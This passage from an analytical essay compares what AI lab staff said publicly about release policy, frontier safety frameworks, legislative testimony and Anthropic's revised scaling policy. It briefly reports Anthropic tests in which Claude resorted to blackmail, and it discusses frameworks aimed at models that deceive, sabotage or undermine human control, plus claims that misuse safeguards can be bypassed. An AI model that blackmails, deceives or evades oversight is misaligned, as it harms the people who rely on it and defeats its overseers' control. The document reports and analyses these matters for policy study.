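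This is OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, and it is very different from finishing the experiment in the laboratory. It would have been a decent defence of a small release, but within days Google had offered the model to everyone who used its free Gemini app, and calling a model experimental doesn't make it any less capable. The delay did no known harm, and Doshi's statement that testing had taken place may well be right. But outsiders could not check it until about three weeks after the public had the model, too late for an objection to affect the launch.

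In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise. PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

Google DeepMind's safety policy has since become clearer on part of this. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires staff to assess a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. They may skip this for low-risk deployments, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. That is a much better test than the word "experimental" because it depends on who has the model. But the policy covers when Google assesses a model, not when it publishes the results, which was the lawmakers'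 complaint.

### Four versions of a safety framework

Google DeepMind built the framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another concerns cyberattacks. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework so far.

| Version | Main changes | How staff or the company explained them |
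| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, May 2024 | Sets the first critical capability levels | The science was young and the policy would evolve |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Adds ways to deal with models that might deceive people | Future models might trick people into giving up control |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation, and extends safety reviews to some internal deployments | Large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research can also be risky |
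| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds lower "tracked" levels and tighter security against misuse | Staff wanted to spot less extreme risks sooner |

Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who all worked on safety at Google DeepMind, gave the frankest explanation in a forum post in August 2024 about the first version of the framework. They agreed with critics that it contained no commitments. They said that best practice still had to evolve and that the important thing was whether the work got done, and they pointed out that they had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and reported the results. This answer was fair as long as the reports kept coming, but it made the next year's late model card more damaging.

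Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the second version of the Frontier Safety Framework came out a week before the Paris AI summit and dealt with deceptive models. Discussing the third version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that a model able to speed up AI research might take undirected action, and that a lab would probably build such a model into its own work. They therefore extended safety case reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of such models. In these reviews, staff have to show in detail that they have reduced the risks to a manageable level. OpenAI's argument about adapting to public releases had not covered internal use.

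The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was more tentative about deception. It described its levels for misaligned models as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and attached no explicit rule about when the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 added a rule for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that they might significantly undermine human control. Staff must either reduce the risk to an acceptable level or judge it very unlikely that the model has the tendencies that would make it dangerous. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a mostly favourable review by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the definition of this capability level notably vague. It also criticised the governance section for not specifying who could block a deployment or what would happen if internal teams disagreed.

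Version 3.1 was also the only version without a press release, according to the same review, although the company added a short note to Flynn and colleagues' article from the year before.

Under the framework, when staff judge whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, they can also consider what other public models can do and how well those models' makers have protected them. If a rival's model already gives hackers good help and rarely refuses, a new Gemini model with the same skill would add little danger, so Google could release it with weaker safeguards than it would need if it were first. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every lab follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is the opposite of Anthropic's race to the top. Google DeepMind concedes part of this in the framework's overview, saying that some safeguards protect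 society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

The framework deals mostly with release and much less with whether to keep building. A model that could help with weapons needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, and Google can keep developing it as long as the company judges the weights secure enough. The document describes its aim as "balancing safety with innovation", which is close to "bold and responsible" and leaves the same question open.

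### From Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed giving part of the decision to a US-led standards body, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. The labs would pay for it, as Wall Street firms pay for FINRA, which polices them under government oversight. This was his most definite statement about release, and the proposal would deal with careless rivals better than any lab's own framework could. He thought there was little time, since he expected AGI within "a few short years".

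About three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He said AGI was close and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, put the restructuring in the context of delayed models and a series of departures.

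Koray Kavukcuoglu, first author of the 2022 article on AlphaFold, announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September but did not yet release it to the public. "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," he wrote in a post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Vetted cybersecurity defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without its cyber guardrails. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan would get access to the model next. Google said it was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from the first testers and was also giving the US government early access under a voluntary scheme.

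This is staged release, and the reasoning closely follows Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview. Google supported it with the example of the security company Wiz, which had used Argon to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. Earlier frontier models had missed the flaw. Google didn't say whether anyone had fixed it.

Google also explained itself more fully than in 2025. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. In the report, Google says that Argon had not significantly sped up AI research from end to end, though it was automating some parts of the work.

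On 28 October, four weeks after the Argon announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced what Google called its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. At that pace, defenders who have just started working with one model soon have to prepare for the next.

### What the safety staff defend

Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, defends the release policy. She co-wrote the official explanations of the framework's first and third versions and of Argon's safety, so her public position is hard to tell apart from the company's. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety there, also defended the policy in the 2024 forum post, but on narrower grounds. He and his co-authors argued that the team had done the tests that mattered, and conceded that the policy had gaps.

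Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who has worried about AGI since before the company was founded, talks more about whether its existence has helped than about when to release models. In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that DeepMind had sped up AI progress, though it was hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. He also recalled that hiring anyone to work on AGI safety was difficult in the early years. His remarks are a case for having founded DeepMind, but they don't settle whether it should have released any particular model when it did.

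Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work, has mostly defended working there. In interviews with 80,000 Hours in 2025, he argued that safety researchers can do useful work inside a company that may build AGI, partly by earning decision-makers' trust in their technical advice. His argument could hold even if the company releases models too early, and their work might then matter more.

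All four put their names to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, about a week after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The paper assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so researchers can test safety methods on today's models and correct them as they go. OpenAI had used almost the same assumption a month earlier to argue that deployment aids safety. Google DeepMind's researchers used it to justify a research programme that doesn't depend on releasing the models to the public.

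This evidence doesn't show whether Legg or Nanda would have released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. They may have stayed silent because they agreed, because they weren't involved, or because of limits on what employees may say in public, which Nanda has discussed. Some of their colleagues at Google did sign a joint public statement in July 2026.

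## Did staff tell legislators the same thing as podcast hosts?

Staff mostly described release policy to legislators as they had described it to interviewers. They were less consistent about how badly AI could go wrong and what the law should require. Sam Altman's position changed most clearly. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and in 2025 he told senators that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be disastrous.

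Hearings differ from podcasts because the legislators choose the subject, each has only a few minutes, and many want an answer they can put in a bill. A witness from OpenAI or Anthropic testified at each of the five main hearings between 2019 and 2025, but nobody from Google DeepMind testified at any.

### Clark on GPT-2, June 2019

Four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), OpenAI's policy director explained staged release and the company's partnerships with outside researchers. He wrote that staff had worried about misuse but did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat or weigh it against the model's value to science. They chose caution partly to start a debate about publication norms, and hoped to "evangelize"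 their approach to other researchers.

This was close to what Clark and his colleagues had told 80,000 Hours in February, and franker about the lack of evidence. But he didn't mention his earlier admission that OpenAI had led its press strategy with the model's dangers, or that critics had called the announcement a publicity stunt.

Clark said much less in his spoken testimony. His opening statement never named GPT-2, according to the transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). He said only that OpenAI had been thinking about different ways to release technology, and that science depends on openness. When Representative Chris Stewart asked whether deepfake algorithms should be open source, David Doermann, who had run a Pentagon programme on detecting fakes, said they should. Clark, whose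 employer was withholding a model at the time, didn't answer.

Clark asked the government to measure AI progress, fund research on detecting fakes and educate the public. He suspected that large-scale regulation would be needed later. None of his requests would have restricted OpenAI, but they fitted his view that officials first had to understand what they were responding to. Five years later, he was still recommending that the government monitor AI.

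### Altman asks for a licence, May 2023

Altman went much further when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. In the transcript by Hendrix (2023), Senator John Kennedy asks each witness which rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
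2. The agency would set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release.
3. Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards.

He gave more detail when other senators pressed him. He told Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold for requiring a licence would be the computing power used to train a model, but that he preferred one based on what the model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Mazie Hirono doubted that any agency could license something so vast, he said the scheme was meant for systems approaching AGI, since existing models did not need it. He told Peter Welch that bad regulation could let China get ahead or burden small companies with rules only a large one could afford.

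Josh Hawley asked Altman if he would pause development for six months, as an open letter had recently proposed. Altman said tests and audits mattered more than a pause of fixed length. He expected OpenAI would sometimes find something it didn't understand and need to stop, but said this had not happened yet. This fits his February essay, which said labs might need to slow down at critical moments.

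Altman's account of release policy also matched the essay's. When Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to deploy, Altman instead explained why it deploys models at all. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly, and that people needed experience with AI while it was still weak. On Coons's question, he said only that a model had to meet "a bar of safety" and that OpenAI had spent over six months preparing GPT-4. He didn't mention the essay's argument that reaching AGI sooner might be safer, which senators worried about the pace of AI would probably have questioned.

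Altman was more guarded about the dangers at the hearing than he had been elsewhere. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. When Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

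In January, Altman had told an interviewer at StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Two weeks after the Senate hearing, he signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was willing to discuss extinction in public, but at the hearing he accepted a senator's milder interpretation of his own words.

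Altman was also vaguer with senators about who should pay for harm than he had been on a podcast with Kara Swisher earlier that year. On the podcast, he had agreed that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post, did not cover generative AI, and that developers should not have full immunity. When Senator Dick Durbin reminded him of the interview, Altman said he didn't yet know the right answer, though he later told Senator Lindsey Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection.

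The licensing proposal was specific, and a strict agency could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, but it would not have affected anything OpenAI was selling at the time. Eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he soon said it had no plans to leave. TIME reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. It is consistent to support strict rules for future systems and light ones for current products, but that position was also convenient for OpenAI.

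### Amodei and the two-to-three-year warning, July 2023

Dario Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described his company that day as known for being slow and careful to deploy its technology. In his prepared statement, Amodei made a version of the race-to-the-top argument, saying that Anthropic aimed to lead by example.

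Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned senators that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), he asked them to secure the AI supply chain, test the most powerful models and fund that testing with public money. In his written testimony he said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, much as Altman had in May.

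He soon gave Dwarkesh Patel the same biological warning on a podcast, in more detail. But he also admitted to Patel that Anthropic's strategy had harmful side effects, which his prepared statement to the Senate did not discuss. That autumn he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, an estimate that was not in the prepared statement either.

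These omissions matter more than Clark's in 2019. The senators were deciding whether to regulate companies like Anthropic, and the side effects of competing at the frontier were directly relevant. Amodei would presumably say that he had limited time and used it on the danger he thought Congress could do the most about.

### California tests the labs, 2024

Congress did not create an agency, and the first serious attempt to regulate the labs came from California. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill was weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal because it did not require a licence.

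OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In August 2024, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle the matter. This was compatible with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it when "actual regulation is on the table".

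Anthropic first said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to hold labs responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing particular safety practices beforehand, because nobody yet knew which practices were best. This left labs free to lead by example, as the race to the top requires, but waiting for a catastrophe is a poor way to deal with harm that nobody can undo. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

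Amodei sounded firmer with Lex Fridman that November. He said voluntary policies were not enough, because some companies had none and outsiders couldn't be sure the others would follow theirs. He said he would be worried if nothing had happened by the end of 2025. This is a good argument for a law like SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed by then.

Many staff had been less hesitant. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, so some signatories were contradicting their employers. Their letter is better evidence of independent judgement than a podcast interview in which an employee agrees with company policy.

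Saunders also testified that month to the subcommittee that had questioned Altman and Amodei, at a hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press. He said that for long periods OpenAI had security flaws that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Altman had told the same subcommittee that OpenAI made significant efforts to build safety into its systems "at all levels". Both statements could be true, since a company can work hard on how its models behave and still guard their weights poorly. But senators could not have learned from Altman's testimony about the flaws Saunders described.

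### Altman returns, May 2025

Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers at Altman's next congressional hearing as largely friendly and deferential. The Senate Commerce Committee had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race", and most of the discussion was about chips, electricity and China.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman asked for more infrastructure and warned against letting authoritarian AI prevail. In a short passage on safety, he said that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. The statement mentioned neither licensing nor iterative deployment, although OpenAI had published a long defence of iterative deployment two months earlier.

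Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be if America adopted "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (transcript by Lima-Strong, 2025). Cruz had used SB 1047 as an example, saying it was "overwhelmingly defeated". Altman did not correct him, although both houses of California's legislature had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and it contained no approval process.

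| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government approval | Wanted a licence for models above a capability threshold | Called a heavy-handed approval process "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Wanted a government agency to set them | Wanted industry to work them out first |
| China | Named it as one danger of bad regulation | Made American leadership his main theme |
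| Arrival of AGI | Unsure, but perhaps not very far off | Expected it during President Trump's term |

Altman told Cruz that AI companies need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country that restricts any of these will fall behind. He said that if American companies can't build the products people want, people will use someone else's. He was also nervous about setting standards too early. Most of this concerns rules on data and infrastructure. Only the point about products is an argument against requiring approval before release, and he didn't explain why a test for the few most powerful models would keep companies from building those products.

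Altman supported some regulation. He told Amy Klobuchar that rules based on risk made sense, and told Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient. But he added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of policy going too far. When Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

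Altman had said something similar a month earlier at TED, when Chris Anderson asked him on stage whether he still wanted the licensing agency. He replied that he had learned more about how government works and no longer thought the agency was quite the right proposal, but that advanced systems would still need some kind of external safety testing. His written testimony to the Senate left out external testing.

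### Why did he change his mind?

Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025 may differ because he was answering different questions. In 2023 he proposed licences for a few very powerful future systems, and in 2025 he rejected a heavy-handed process for AI in general. Cruz's wording also made it easy to say no. But in 2023 Altman had wanted models to pass specific tests before anyone deployed them, which is a form of prior approval. When answering Hirono, he had carefully distinguished between current and future systems, and he could have done the same for Cruz.

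He explained the change by saying he had learned something, but he didn't say what. Competition from China wasn't the new information, because he had already raised it with Welch in 2023. He may well have taken it more seriously by 2025, when Chinese labs had strong models and he told Cruz that America's lead was not "a huge amount of time".

His timeline makes the change harder to justify. In 2023 he said licensing would become necessary as AI approached AGI. In 2025 he told the Senate that AGI would arrive by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. If both statements were right, Congress had less than four years to create the agency he had asked for, yet he was now warning against that sort of oversight.

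In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed political mood. Microsoft's similar change in position gives this some support. The company had also backed licensing for highly capable models in 2023, but in 2025 its president, Brad Smith, sat beside Altman and warned against pre-approval requirements. It seems unlikely that both men reached the same conclusion independently. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so the two companies' commercial interests could explain the agreement too.

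Commercial interest fits the dates better than the change in mood, which can't be the whole explanation because OpenAI was already opposing SB 1047 before Trump won the 2024 election. In 2023 the licence would have applied only to systems that did not exist yet, so OpenAI could look responsible by asking for it without restricting its existing products. By 2025 it might have applied to the company's next few products. The new administration then made it easy for OpenAI to abandon its old position. This doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023. Marcus, who often criticises him, told the senators that year that Altman's fear seemed sincere.

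### Clark returns, and California tries again

On 25 June 2025 Clark, now representing Anthropic, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and more federal capacity to test models for national security risks. He told members that Anthropic expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. He also described Anthropic tests in which Claude had resorted to blackmail, and said nobody would want a system that occasionally did this to design its successor.

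Clark had sounded calmer in May on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast. He expected AI to bring economic growth of roughly 3% to 5% a year, and acknowledged that others in the field expected more. He wasn't contradicting himself, since a technology can be transformative without quickly showing up in growth figures. But he gave Cowen reasons why change might be slow, and later stressed to the committee how little time was left to act.

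Both OpenAI and Anthropic moved away from supporting compulsory checks before release. In 2023 Amodei wanted models to have to pass tests, but in June 2025 he argued in the New York Times for a federal law that would make labs publish how they test their models and manage serious risks. OpenAI's retreat attracted more attention because Altman had used the word "license" and then "disastrous". Amodei later called for stronger legislation again.

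In September 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also by Wiener, which makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Clark said the company would have preferred a federal standard but considered this a solid blueprint. Supporting it committed Anthropic to fairly little new work, since the company already published a framework. The law does more to restrain labs that would otherwise publish nothing, or publish a policy and ignore it.

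OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In an August letter, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom to treat labs as complying with state rules if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before, publicly called the letter misleading.

In October, a current employee criticised OpenAI's political tactics. Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, said OpenAI had used a subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand the group's private messages about the bill. Kwon replied that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding groups that took Musk's side. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Staff had criticised Sora 2 about ten days earlier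 without any such warning. If a senior employee felt that exposed when he criticised the company's political tactics, we can't infer much from his colleagues' silence about whether they agreed with them.

SB 53 also lets each lab decide most of what goes in its safety framework. A lab can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

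## How did Anthropic staff handle the end of the promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP and dropped its promise to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough. Staff who spoke publicly mostly supported the change but disagreed about what the company had promised. Some thought nobody should have read the old policy as a promise to pause, while others had told people to read it that way.

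### How the first policy worked

Anthropic built its first RSP, issued in September 2023, around if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, the company would either have stated safeguards in place or delay. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The Claude models of the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of acting on their own. These models needed stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of their weights.

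Staff had to test for dangerous capabilities every three months. The tests had to give warning about a sixfold increase in effective computing power before the threshold, so that the company had time to prepare. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the full sentence, which was in bold on the second page. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, but promised to write the next set of conditions by the time it reached ASL-3.

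The policy also had exceptions, which Williams and Freund show growing over time in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the think tank GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in version 2.0, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, although it made the promise depend on what rivals did.

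The company also took the details seriously. In October 2024 it reported its own small breaches of the policy, including a round of tests completed three days late, according to Anthropic's version log (2026). Reporting such small breaches gives readers some reason to think the company will also keep the larger promise.

### What staff said in 2023 and 2024

Evan Hubinger defended the policy in October 2023 in a forum post called "RSPs are pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask labs to write that condition into their policies. He said that someone with no such condition wants AI development to stop for good, which he thought was not yet realistic. He later said the post also made clear that the plan depended on governments turning these policies into regulation.

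In an online exchange from the same period, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, or for how long. Hubinger replied that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear, pointed to the bolded sentence, and called such criticisms "exceedingly lazy takes". According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point.

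Nick Joseph, who led model training at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in a 2024 interview that he liked the policy because its incentives put safety work under the same pressure as product work. If Anthropic reached ASL-3 without adequate safeguards, it could not release the model or earn money from it. The safeguards had to work, no matter how much money or effort the company had spent on them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had developed the basic idea with the evaluator METR in 2023. That October, he wrote that people with very different estimates of the danger could all support pausing under certain conditions, and that this agreement would make well-designed regulation easier to get. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments, he wrote that companies would delay development or deployment "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. But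 he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop following its commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP.

Anyone who relied on Hubinger's or Joseph's account would have expected Anthropic to halt if it could not meet its own standards, while anyone who relied on Karnofsky's would have expected an exception if a less careful rival was close.

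### The thresholds come closer

The policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Staff could no longer make a good enough case that the model would not help novices produce biological weapons. They had already built classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, so they did not have to pause. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have had these safeguards ready without something very like the RSP. The work needed busy people in many departments to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared goal.

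How much protection they achieved is less certain. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that someone could still get around any model's safeguards with about ten hours' effort, a small fraction of the time needed to build a weapon. He admitted he had spent only about five hours studying the question. Karnofsky himself was unsure that the result had justified the attention it got.

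Anthropic also slightly narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before the company had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The old wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and it probably was, but it showed how easily the company could change a requirement as the deadline approached.

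The next threshold, AI R&D-4, was the point at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If a model had passed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold.

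### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Anthropic would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, subject to the escape clause | No commitment to pause whenever risks are too high |
| Safeguards already in use | ASL-3 | Keeps ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| Stronger safeguards for later models | Anthropic's own obligation, which it could lower if rivals did less | A recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic follows if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
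| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, starting with the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at which AI would fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Dangers covered | Included radiological and nuclear weapons | Drops these and adds sabotage by AI systems |
| Regular publications | Reports on individual models | Adds a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

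Anthropic weakened its promises about models it had not yet built, where the old policy mattered most, but did not lower any safeguard it was already using. For instance, it had planned to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by states, but now only recommended this for the industry as a whole. It kept the Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its procedures. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any more effective safeguard that a rival adopted, if it could do so at a similar cost.

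A Risk Report gives Anthropic's overall view of the danger from its models and its reasons for continuing. It also covers unreleased models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. The Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Anthropic amended the policy three times that spring. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that the AI research threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This made clear that the company had not ruled out pausing, but it restored nothing that version 3.0 had removed, since any company is free to pause. Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing Anthropic's board, request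 external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

### The company's two reasons

Anthropic's first reason for ending the promise was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It added that it would lose its ability to do safety research, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. But it expected that one company could not implement some later safeguards alone. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

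Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He could see no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either.

The problem is real, but it explains only part of the change. The old escape clause already let Anthropic continue if a careless rival passed a threshold first. Mowshowitz points out that Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic pass the threshold first, unless it has a clear lead. A company that is slightly ahead can therefore cite the danger of rivals catching up, while its rivals cite the danger of staying behind. One commenter on Karnofsky's post added that a cautious developer may not stay cautious. A careful lab that speeds up to keep pace with a careless one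 is less careful as a result.

The second reason was that the old thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice when a model crossed them. Anthropic's own staff judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and deciding that it had could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that under the old rules staff would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that their safeguards met the standard. He expected reports to be more honest when less depended on their conclusions.

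Anthropic made this point more gently in its official announcement. It described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model passes the quick biology tests, so staff can't argue that the risk is low, but there isn't enough evidence to argue that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company said it had applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. It did so in 2025, when those safeguards were affordable.

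This reason is more convincing than the other, but also more awkward for Anthropic, because it amounts to admitting that the company could not trust itself to apply its own rule. Instead of removing the penalty, Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky replied that external review was still experimental, and that suitable reviewers were hard to find because many candidates had social ties to Anthropic's staff or might want donations from them. Version 3.0 therefore required outside review only for extremely capable models in certain circumstances, although Anthropic started trial reviews earlier.

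Risk Reports have a milder version of the same weakness, since Anthropic writes them. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of that August's report. Its best guess was that the risk from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic said, but it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the dispute.

### Three defences of the change

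Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to TIME. He said that stopping training would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that this was a U-turn, saying Anthropic was committed to doing as well as its competitors or better if all of them were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation.

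Karnofsky, writing in his own name, gave a different explanation. He said the weak prospects for strong global action were already known and had not prompted the revision. He mainly wanted to correct design flaws in a policy he had always thought of as a first version. In his view, the company had set its goals by asking in the abstract what would make risks low, when it should have chosen goals that were ambitious but achievable. He said impossible goals distorted priorities and gave staff no realistic plan. He didn't think unilateral commitments had ever been a good idea, and he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making them.

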